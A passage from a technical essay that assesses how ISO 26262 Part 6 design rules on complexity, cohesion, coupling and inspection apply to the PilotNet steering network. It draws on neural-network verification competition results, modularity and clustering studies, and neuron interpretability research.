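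The count is useless as a limit. A toy network with ten ReLUs already has a complexity of 11, so McCabe's limit would rule out practically every neural network, good or bad. The count also depends on the programming style. Three programs for PilotNet would all steer the car in the same way but have very different counts. With loops, no function in the code exceeds 8. If a code generator wrote out every operation separately, with an if-statement for each ReLU, the network would score 107,033. If the generator replaced those if-statements with the processor's "maximum of two numbers" instruction, there would be no branches and the score would be 1.

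### The standard's own signs of high complexity

Note 2 to Table 3 lists eight signs that a design is too complex, rather than numerical limits, and most of them call for judgement. PilotNet clearly shows three of the signs and clearly lacks two. The assessment of the other three depends on whether the analyst looks at the inference code or at the trained function.

| Sign of high complexity | Does PilotNet show it? |
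|---|---|
| Highly branched control flow or data flow | Not in the code. In the trained function, yes: 1,152 values each feed all 100 neurons of the next layer |
| Too many requirements on one element | Yes. One unit carries every requirement on how the car follows its lane |
| Too many interfaces or interactions | No. One image goes in and one number comes out |
| Complex data types or too many parameters | Not in the code's functions, which take a few arrays. Yes, if weights count as parameters |
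| Too many global variables | No. The code needs none |
| Difficulty showing that error detection and handling are suitable and complete | Yes. The network outputs a steering command for any image, good or bad |
| Difficulty reaching the required test coverage | Not for lines of code. Yes, for combinations of ReLUs |
| Comprehensible only to a few experts | Yes, and no expert can fully explain the weights either |

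In ordinary software, "parameters" are values that one part of a program passes to another, or settings that engineers adjust. The inference functions have few parameters in that sense. But having many parameters is a sign of complexity because people lose track of what so many values do, and that concern certainly applies to 252,219 weights and biases.

Error handling is easy to overlook. Bojarski and colleagues gave PilotNet an image of a forest with no road and found that the first two layers of feature maps contained mostly noise. The network's only output is for steering, so it would still issue a command, and another part of the system has to detect the problem.

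McCabe's approach to test coverage requires one test per independent path, or 107,033 tests here. PilotNet processes 30 images a second, so it can process that many in only about an hour. However, an hour of motorway driving would probably repeat much the same patterns, and testing every possible combination of branches is infeasible at any speed.

The last sign undermines the others because, as Salay and colleagues point out, people who can't see how a learned component works also can't judge how complex it is. They therefore can't tell whether it meets the principle of restricted size. An assessor who can't decide should treat the network as complex, and Note 2 is sufficient grounds for doing so without a numerical threshold.

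### Parameters and linear regions

Developers may still want a numerical measure, if only to compare candidate networks. The parameter count is the obvious choice because it is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on how somebody writes the code. But it can rank a network's layers very differently from the ReLU count. PilotNet's first convolutional layer has 68% of the network's ReLUs but less than 1% of its parameters, while the first fully connected layer has 46% of the parameters but only 100 ReLUs. A team trying to simplify the network would work on different layers depending on which count it wanted to reduce.

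Linear regions are a more principled measure because they describe the function that the network computes. For a given pattern of active ReLUs, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition, so the output is a linear formula in the 39,600 input values. All images that produce the same pattern share this formula and form a region. The network's function consists of these linear pieces, and a network with more regions can represent a more intricate function.

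In a network with two inputs and a single layer of three ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a line in the input plane. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the $2^3 = 8$ combinations of on and off. For PilotNet, counting the regions exactly is infeasible, and the upper bound of $2^{107{,}032}$ is too loose to be useful for comparisons.

Engineers could instead count regions locally, for example by blending one camera frame gradually into the next and recording how often a ReLU switches on or off. A high count would mean that the steering formula changes many times between two nearly identical scenes. The steering angle itself may still change little, since neighbouring formulas may give nearly the same answer. Plotting the steering angle directly would take less work.

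### What formal verifiers can handle

A third option is to set the limit where formal verification stops working. This has some appeal for a safety standard, because one reason to keep components small is so that analysts can prove things about them. The best evidence comes from an annual competition for software that verifies neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest one.

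Each task combines a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no small change to the pixels of a given image can change the network's answer. The tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample in time. The leading tools start by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron over all the allowed inputs. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative in that range, the ReLU behaves like a fixed formula. Otherwise it is undecided. The tool splits the problem into cases only for undecided ReLUs or where it needs a tighter range. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on how many ReLUs are undecided for that property, which can be far fewer than the total.

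These are some results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. The "decided" column includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (stability) | 275 | under 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing from images | 203,000 | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
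| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine whether the tool finishes a task. It finished every task on VGGNet, the largest network in the table, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the VGGNet tasks had time limits twelve times as long on average, some of them changed only a single pixel, and the organisers of the transformer tasks had removed the easy ones. The property, the time limit and the type of network all matter at least as much as size. The choice of tool matters too. On the 275-parameter drone controller, the top two tools decided all 80 tasks and the third decided nine.

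Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether such proofs are right because its creators removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. The competition marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which had one, had at least one answer marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. A developer who relies on a verifier in a safety case therefore needs evidence that the tool is trustworthy.

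The taxiing network is the closest match to PilotNet. It uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, and at 203,000 parameters it is a little smaller than PilotNet. Nine of the tools decided all 60 tasks, partly because the network includes an image generator, so its input is only four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. The proofs therefore cover every image the generator can produce within the given ranges, but not every image a real camera might take. PilotNet is probably small enough for a similar analysis, but the developer would need a trustworthy generator of road scenes and a property worth proving.

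For the traffic sign networks, the tools found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, proved none, and left nine undecided. A faster verifier would not change the 36 failures, because the networks violate those properties.

Two other benchmarks show how loosely verification difficulty is tied to the design of a function. One, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. The top two tools still decided all 120 tasks, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, decided only 78%. In the other benchmark, the original system was a tree of small networks in which the first network chose which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the benchmark replaced the tree, a hierarchy that people could follow, with a single larger network. A file format that the competition introduced in 2026 can describe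 several networks at once, which may reduce the need for such replacements.

Size can still matter when everything else stays the same. Ladner and colleagues compare standard and wider versions of three image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds per task. Widening one network raised the share of tasks that timed out from 6.58% to 14.33%, while widening another made little difference (1.34% and 1.32%). A developer can't take a maximum size from these results, but could at least justify one by fixing a tool, a property and a time limit, then checking how many tasks remain undecided as the network grows.

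### Does any measure predict faults?

In conventional software, long and complicated functions tend to contain more faults, though much of this is because more code has more places for mistakes. The link is weaker for neural networks because engineers do not write the weights one at a time, so each extra weight is not another chance for them to make a mistake.

The competition was not designed to answer this question, but its networks provide limited evidence. In all three pairs of classifiers, the wider version made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary test images. In the pair where timeouts more than doubled, accuracy rose from 83.54% to 85.37%. The share of images for which the tool could prove a correct and stable answer fell from 66.04% to 60.28%, but this does not necessarily mean that the wide network is less robust. If all the timed-out tasks turned out to be provable, the totals would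 be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. A timeout is a problem for an assurance argument, but it is not a fault in the network.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to error rate in the traffic sign networks. A network with 905,120 parameters misclassified 4.7% of German signs, while one with 1,005,584 misclassified 18.5%. The second network probably did worse because it used smaller images and restricted every weight to plus or minus one, neither of which the parameter count reflects.

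To find out whether a measure predicts dangerous steering, researchers would have to train many networks of different sizes on the same driving data, count their failures on the road or in a simulator, and check whether adding the measure predicts those failures better than ordinary test results alone. Until somebody shows that it does for a network like PilotNet, a developer should not present a low score on any of these measures as evidence that the network is safe. The scores are more useful for estimating how much work the analysis will take.

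### Hand-written driving software is also large

Holding PilotNet to a standard that other driving software does not meet would be unfair. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262 Software Guidelines*, Tabani and colleagues (2019) measured Apollo, Baidu's driving software, against many of ISO 26262's recommendations on design, implementation and testing. They describe autonomous driving software as larger and more complex than a car's other software. They add that developers wrote much of it for the mainstream market, not for cars or other critical uses, so it is uncertain how far it follows the safety guidelines.

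An assessor should compare PilotNet with the modular driving software that a company would actually use instead, including its oversized functions and borrowed libraries. Comparing it with a tidy textbook tracker will make the network look worse than it should. The modular software still has an advantage over PilotNet, because engineers can find a function with a complexity of 40, read it and split it up.

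## Checking cohesion and coupling

If PilotNet counts as one component with one unit, a developer can argue that it is cohesive, because everything in it exists to steer, and loosely coupled, because it sends only one number to the rest of the car. The coupling argument is sound for the network's external connections. The cohesion argument depends on how broadly the developer defines the purpose. All the software in a car exists to operate the car, but nobody would accept it as one cohesive component for that reason. A modular design would at least separate finding the lane from choosing a steering command, so an assessor should ask whether anything inside the network keeps such jobs apart.

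### Grouping neurons by their weights

One way to look for separate parts is to treat the network as a graph, in which each neuron is a node and each weight is a link. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight. A good division into groups puts strong links inside the groups and leaves only weak ones between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division into $k$ groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

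$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links from group $X_i$ to the rest of the network. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the link strengths at every neuron in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

If two groups each have internal links of total strength 9, and the links between them have total strength 2, each group has a volume of 2·9 + 2 = 20 and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If each group's internal links total 5 and the links between the groups total 10, the volume is still 20, but the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of link strength that leaves a group, which is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Randomly splitting the neurons of an unstructured network into two equal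 groups would also give about 50%, so an n-cut of 1.0 for two groups means that the division is no better than chance.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long for all but small networks, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. This method computes $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link strengths, uses them as coordinates for each neuron, and groups neurons that lie close together. They then randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the calculation. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the structure comes from how training arranged the weights, since the copies have the same layers and weight values.

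The main experiments used small fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The results below are for networks that had 90% of their weights pruned and were each divided into ten groups. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step.

| Training | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Strength leaving a group, trained | Strength leaving a group, shuffled |
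|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.14 | 7.40 | 71% | 74% |
| MNIST with dropout | 6.69 | 7.42 | 67% | 74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.98 | 7.26 | 70% | 73% |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout | 6.46 | 7.34 | 65% | 73% |

The effect is real but small. Of the 40 networks behind these averages, 39 scored lower than all 320 of their shuffled copies. But even in the best row, about two-thirds of the link strength leaves the group, compared with 10% in the well-separated toy case. Software components with that much traffic between them would not count as loosely coupled.

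Convolutional networks gave mixed results. Six large image classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled copies unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning. Comparing raw n-cuts can also mislead when networks differ in depth. With 12 groups, untrained mid-sized networks scored about 8.5, while untrained networks with three convolutional layers scored about 10.9. The deeper networks probably scored lower because distant layers have no direct links, so a group of neighbouring layers looks like a module.

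The training task also affects how clustered a network is. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on images of two digits side by side to output the last digit of their sum. They trained others to identify a single digit from two examples of it in the same image. The networks trained to add were more clustered than the others, relative to their shuffled copies, as one would expect if separate groups of neurons processed the two digits.

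For PilotNet, the convolutional version of the method would cover 236 filters and the 9,760 links between them. It would leave out the fully connected layers, which hold 48% of the parameters and any part of the network that corresponds to control. An engineer could analyse those layers separately, but would then have no score for the connections between the convolutional and fully connected layers, where a perception component would meet a controller.

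### Separate wiring without separate functions

A low n-cut is evidence that groups of neurons are wired separately, but not that they serve separate purposes, which is the concern of Part 6. Suppose two groups of neurons in PilotNet both detected the left lane marking and had no links to each other. Their n-cut would be zero, but an engineer correcting how the network handles lane markings would have to change both. Weak links don't guarantee separation either, because a single weak signal can decide the output if it arrives at the right moment.

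Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the relationship between wiring and function in a network with two modules of 25 neurons. Each module received an image of one digit and had to recognise it. The correct answer also depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed, so the modules needed to share roughly one bit of information. The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed, and measured the separation of the wiring by

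$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules have no connections. To measure specialisation, they checked how well each digit could be read from each module's activity, what happened when they disabled a module, and how the activity varied with each digit.

A network with $Q$ above 0.4 is usually considered very modular. In this set-up, that requires $p$ to be below about 11%. If every connection counts equally, a $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to an n-cut of 0.2. Even at this level of modularity, the modules were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when the connections between modules had almost disappeared.

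Two of their other findings are discouraging for PilotNet. Modules specialised much less when they shared an input, and they did not specialise when the things they had to recognise were strongly correlated. PilotNet's neurons all depend on one camera image, in which the lane markings, the road edge and the car ahead usually follow the same curve. Small modules specialised more because neither could do the whole task alone, so a tight limit on size may help. These results come from a toy network, however, and may not hold for driving.

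The n-cut counts only direct links between neurons, but signals also travel through several neurons in succession. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that separate wiring produces separate functions only if these longer paths also stay within the modules. Training can push a network towards separate groups, but these may not have separate functions either. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), a penalty that forces weights to cluster reduces accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles.

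### Removing parts of a network

A more direct test of function is to disable part of a network and see what goes wrong. The ideal result is a double dissociation, in which removing one part damages function A but not B, and removing another does the reverse. For PilotNet, an engineer might look for filters whose removal ruins steering on bends but not lane-keeping on straight roads, and for others with the opposite effect.

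Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this kind of test to groups found by clustering. They compared removing each group, one layer at a time, with removing 19 same-sized random sets of neurons from the same layer. In VGG-16, removing a group found from the weights caused an accuracy drop roughly 50% larger on average than removing a random set. In the CIFAR-10 network, the drop for a typical group found from the weights was only about half that for a random set, although an unusually large number of groups were still very damaging to remove.

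Removing a group that serves every purpose also causes damage, so damage alone does not show cohesion. Hod and colleagues therefore checked whether the damage fell mainly on particular classes, such as dogs or ships. In every network they tested this way, the damage was on average spread more evenly over the classes than it was for random sets.

Hod and colleagues had more success with visual features. They generated an artificial image to excite each group as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can excite a whole group only if the group's neurons respond to related things. In VGG-16, the groups responded roughly 10–15% more strongly than random sets. In the CIFAR-10 network, groups chosen because their neurons were active together responded about twice as strongly as random sets. This result is partly circular, since neurons that are active together on real images will tend to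 respond to the same artificial one. Groups chosen using the same network's weights responded either more weakly than random sets or barely more strongly. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups worth a closer look, and it does not identify what any group does.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and chose a subtask. They then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. The remaining weights are enough to perform the subtask. Deleting them from the original network shows whether they are also necessary.

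In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. It used partly different weights for each, especially in the hidden layers, which is some evidence of specialisation. In a second experiment, a network had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. The table gives the accuracy for a plain feedforward network and for an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps.

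| Weights in use | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those kept for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those kept for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Csordás and colleagues found that their networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. Whether two operations shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. The researchers suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty learning to route different data to one place without altering the data on the way.

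Duplication matters for safety because correcting one copy leaves the other unchanged. PilotNet's convolutional layers avoid some of this duplication, since each filter applies the same weights across the whole image. Its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 18 positions in a feature map. It could therefore learn to handle left and right bends separately, in which case fixing a fault on left bends might not fix it on right bends.

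When Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on every CIFAR-10 class except one, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the rest, so some weights did serve individual classes. (Without the "airplane" weights, the network often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.) This need not contradict Hod and colleagues, who removed groups of neurons rather than individual weights, because one neuron can serve many functions through different weights. Csordás and colleagues also searched for weights specific to a class, while Hod and colleagues tested groups that an algorithm had chosen without reference to classes. An assessor who reads that a network "is modular" or "is not modular" should therefore ask which parts the test removed and how the testers chose them.

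### Functions that share neurons

Two functions can be separate even if every neuron takes part in both. Suppose one neuron in a steering network encodes the car's lane position plus the road's curvature, and another encodes the position minus the curvature. Removing either neuron damages both quantities. But half the sum of their activations is the position, and half the difference is the curvature, so an engineer could remove one quantity and leave the other intact.

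In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for such combinations in trained networks. They used three increasingly flexible methods: sorting the neurons into groups, rotating the space of neuron activity, and applying almost any reversible linear transformation. They tested a recurrent network on two unrelated tasks, using a score that is higher when removing one part harms only one task. They also tested how well Swin-Base, an image network, could be split into a part for a picture's content and a part for its artistic style. They counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours shared its style in the "style" part and in the "content" part, and took the ratio. They did the same for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

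| Allowed change | Recurrent network, score | Swin-Base, style ratio | Swin-Base, content ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Reversible linear transformation | 0.47 | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Sorting neurons revealed almost no separation in either network, while the more flexible methods revealed clear separation. Most of the other image networks tested showed the same pattern. The ResNet family was the main exception, because its style information was hard to separate. The activation function also mattered. The recurrent network in the table used tanh, a curve that flattens at both ends. A version with softplus, a smoothed ReLU, scored 0.59 when its neurons were simply divided into two groups. PilotNet versions that use ReLU may therefore be easier to divide by neuron, although steering is a single task and the recurrent networks had learned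 eleven.

This work weakens the older negative results, which came mostly from searches for groups of neurons or weights, but it does not give a developer a component in the sense of Table 3. The method requires naming both functions in advance and can't reveal a third one that nobody thought of. The experiments on image networks measured similarity between images and did not remove anything, so it is unknown whether deleting "style" would leave object recognition intact. As with groups of neurons found after training, nothing in the network enforces the boundary.

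### What single neurons respond to

A neuron is too small to be a useful software unit, but a network would be easier to review if each neuron had a single purpose. For years, most researchers thought such neurons were rare. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. Its example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

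Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped produce some of that early evidence but now thinks it was misread. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls these figures preliminary and notes that they depend on what counts as "one thing".

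The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a related model more formally. Given written descriptions of the model's neurons, another AI model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternative was random text. The paper still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron pushes a model towards the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its effect is the same. Cohesion in Part 6 is about purpose, so it is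 better to judge a neuron by its effect than by its inputs, and many neurons that once looked incoherent may pass on that basis.

However, cohesive neurons do not make a network simple. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A reviewer who understood all of those neurons would still have to work out how they combine. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects unrelated concepts to overlap in the residual stream, the shared channel that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, even if they do not overlap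 in the neurons. This channel resembles a large global variable. PilotNet has no residual stream, but driving models built on transformers have one.

The best recent evidence for vision also comes from Cammarata. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable, though the smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds of car.

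None of these studies covers a driving network, and the result may not carry over. InceptionV1 learns to tell a thousand labelled categories apart, so representing them separately improves its training performance. PilotNet learns from a single steering number, so distinguishing a parked van from a hedge doesn't help if both call for the same steering. Because PilotNet is also small, its neurons might represent coarse features such as "something solid on the left". A team could check this with fairly little work, since PilotNet has only 396 distinct filters and hidden neurons. The next section covers methods for following how they work together.

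### How far a change spreads

Engineers notice coupling most when they change something. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem as "changing anything changes everything". They argue that a trained model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how the model uses all the others.

New training data about one input can change the weight given to another, as a weighted average shows. A program might estimate a car's position in its lane from two independent readings, one from the left marking and one from the right. If both are equally noisy, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If new training data includes many worn right-hand markings, and the variance of the right-hand reading becomes four times as large, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2, because they are proportional to one over the variance. The weight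 on the left reading rises by 60%, although the left markings haven't changed. In PilotNet, retraining can make this kind of adjustment in every layer.

Salay and colleagues argue that a network's internal structure can change arbitrarily between training runs, but the evidence from the clustering and mask experiments is more mixed. The degree of clustering is quite repeatable. Across ten MNIST networks with dropout and pruning, the n-cut for seven groups averaged 4.22, with a standard deviation of only 0.035. That does not mean that the same neurons were grouped together each time, or that the groups had the same functions.

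Csordás and colleagues' double-addition results show that networks can behave identically and still differ inside. Their feedforward networks all computed $a+b$ with 100% accuracy. Deleting the weights kept for that sum reduced average accuracy to 20%, with a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points across runs, so some networks evidently had more redundancy than others. For the LSTMs, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, so the variation depends on the type of network.

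Further training from existing weights may preserve more of what each neuron does than training from scratch. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned language models with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Neurons can still take on new functions over time. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A description that was accurate for one release could therefore be incomplete for the next, even if the neuron kept its original function.

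Changes in behaviour need a separate check because average accuracy can hide them. If two versions of PilotNet each steer badly in 5% of test frames, they may fail in the same frames or in entirely different ones. If the frames are entirely different, the update has introduced failures in 5% of the test frames, all of which the old version handled well, but the average accuracy is unchanged. Developers should therefore compare the two versions' steering commands frame by frame.

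To measure how much retraining changes the network internally, developers could train ten copies, show them all the same road images, and pair each neuron in one copy with the neuron in another whose activity is most similar, regardless of its position. The share of neurons with a close match would indicate how much of an earlier analysis is likely to still hold after retraining. Developers should also compare an old release with an update trained from its weights, because many released updates will be made this way.

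## Inspecting the design of a trained network

Part 6 requires developers to verify an architectural design as well as structure it, and much of that work consists of people reading the design. In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through it and they raise problems as they go. An inspection is more formal, with set roles, criteria and recorded findings. ISO rates both in Table 4, along with six other methods ("o" means no recommendation for or against):

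| Entry | Method | A | B | C | D | Usable on PilotNet's trained function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o | Only as far as people can interpret it |
| 1b | Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Only as far as people can interpret it |
| 1c | Simulation of dynamic behaviour | + | + | + | ++ | Yes, in a driving simulator |
| 1d | Prototype generation | o | o | + | ++ | Yes, in a test car |
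| 1e | Formal verification | o | o | + | + | For narrow properties |
| 1f | Control flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ | Hardly, since the same layers run for every image |
| 1g | Data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ | It shows which pixels can matter, but not how much |
| 1h | Scheduling analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ | Yes, since the amount of computation is fixed |

If PilotNet is one component with one unit, Table 7, which covers unit verification, applies to the same object as Table 4 and gives walk-throughs and inspections the same ratings. Clause 9 also requires evidence that the unit contains no undesired functionality, which is a good reason to look inside it. Suppose a programmer left in a line that doubles the steering command once the odometer passes 100,000 km. Tests on new cars would never trigger it, but a reviewer could spot it quickly. A network may also have learned a response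 that ordinary tests never trigger, and it is much less clear that a reviewer could spot that.

### What reviewers look for in ordinary software

The *Architecture Inspection Checklist* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, is a typical example. People answer 14 of its 16 questions by hand. Reviewers check whether each element traces back to a requirement, whether data and control flow are correct, and whether the interfaces are small and well defined. They also look at naming, timing, memory use and how easy the design would be to modify. To limit complexity, the checklist requires the author to write a rationale for any element with more than three of a listed item, such as interfaces or function parameters.

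In the emergency-braking example, a reviewer might notice that nobody has specified what the tracker outputs when the radar returns no points. The reviewer can point to the interface, explain the problem and say what would fix it. A reviewer can comment on PilotNet's external interface in the same way, but not on its weights, because nobody can state the purpose of any one of them.

### How many of the standard's methods survive

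Salay and Czarnecki quantify this loss with a score for each ASIL $a$:

$$S(a)=\frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ is still usable and 0 if it is not. $R(m,a)$ is 2 for a highly recommended method, 1 for a recommended one and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the four ASILs gives the figures stated earlier, with 26% of verification methods and 97% of testing methods still usable when there is a specification but no interpretability. The verification score is low because walk-throughs and inspections need a person who can follow the design, and analysts often need to understand an implementation to interpret the results of other methods, such as static analysis.

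These scores use the 2011 edition, but the formula also works on the 2018 version of Table 4. At ASIL D, the ratings add up to 13. If only simulation, prototypes and scheduling analysis are usable, the score is 6/13, or 46%, and the average over all four ASILs is 35%. If reviewers could also do meaningful walk-throughs and inspections, the average would rise to 65%.

The scores count a method as usable even if it reveals little. For example, Salay and Czarnecki count fault injection as applicable because a tester can change a network's weights at random. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, objects that corrupting one weight among millions reveals little about robustness, and that nobody can test all the combinations. The 97% is therefore a generous estimate of how much useful testing is left. As an alternative to fault injection,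 Henriksson suggests keeping dropout switched on during testing and running each image through the network several times to see how much the answer varies.

In their earlier paper, Salay and colleagues sorted the techniques in the 2011 edition into three groups. They counted 75 techniques in Part 6, 34 of which apply to units.

- **Usable as they are.** These are mostly black-box techniques, such as boundary-value analysis, for which it doesn't matter how the component works inside.
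- **Usable if adapted.** Walk-throughs are in this group, because reviewers can't follow a neural network the way they follow code.
- **Not applicable.** The rule against using a variable name twice has no equivalent in a trained model.

Roughly 14 of the 34 unit-level techniques (about 40%) are in the last group. The ten coding principles discussed earlier could account for most of these. Many of the highly recommended techniques carry over unchanged, but mainly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller. Henriksson, citing this analysis, says that roughly two in three techniques at ASIL D either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting.

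Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard state the intent of each technique instead of its details. The rule about variable names is meant to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so another way of preventing that confusion should also count. Inspectors can already apply this approach by asking what each checklist question is for and what evidence about a network would serve that purpose.

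Practitioners have found the standard just as hard to apply. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with experts from the Swedish automotive industry, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The participants could not settle whether a network is a unit or a component, or what test coverage would be sufficient, and they asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure. The answer matters because the standard sets target failure rates for hardware, while Salay and Czarnecki read its software requirements to mean that every failed test is serious. A network with a 1% error rate might meet a hardware-style target, but under the software requirements someone has to assess each error.

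Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in 2017. Twenty-nine said their organisations considered machine learning particularly hard to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency as a more important challenge (a rank correlation of 0.61). None claimed to be an expert, and attitudes have probably changed since then.

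### Step 1: the layer graph and the data flow

An inspection of PilotNet can start with the parts that most resemble ordinary software. NASA's guidance on software inspections makes the author responsible for preparing material that meets predefined entrance criteria. For PilotNet, this material should include a diagram of the layers, the size of every array, the units and sign of the output, and the processing before and after the network. Salay and Czarnecki note that developers already use semi-formal diagrams for layer structures.

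At this step, reviewers should reject the design if the training program and the car supply the colour channels in different orders, or if nobody has stated whether a positive output means left or right.

Data flow analysis can also find less obvious problems. The array sizes given earlier imply that PilotNet's convolutional layers add no padding around the image. The fifth layer's maps are only one value high, and each value depends on 61 of the image's 66 rows of pixels. If the filters start at the top left corner, as is usual, and the normalisation step treats each pixel separately, the bottom five rows and the three rightmost columns cannot affect the steering. These pixels make up 9% of the image and include the part that shows whatever is closest to the car. The omission may be harmless, but a reviewer should record it and ask the author to justify it or change the crop.

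A reviewer cannot reject the third convolutional layer for computing the wrong thing, because nobody specified what it should compute.

### Step 2: the training configuration

Training determines what the network does, so the training configuration is part of the design. Borg and colleagues cite advice from aerospace projects, which worked on neural networks for flight control about a decade before deep learning became common in cars. Developers should put the training data, the network architecture and the learning algorithm under configuration control. Their design documents should also record choices such as the activation function. By that standard, the original PilotNet paper would fail an inspection, since its text does not name the activation function. (It is a research paper, so this is no criticism of its authors.)

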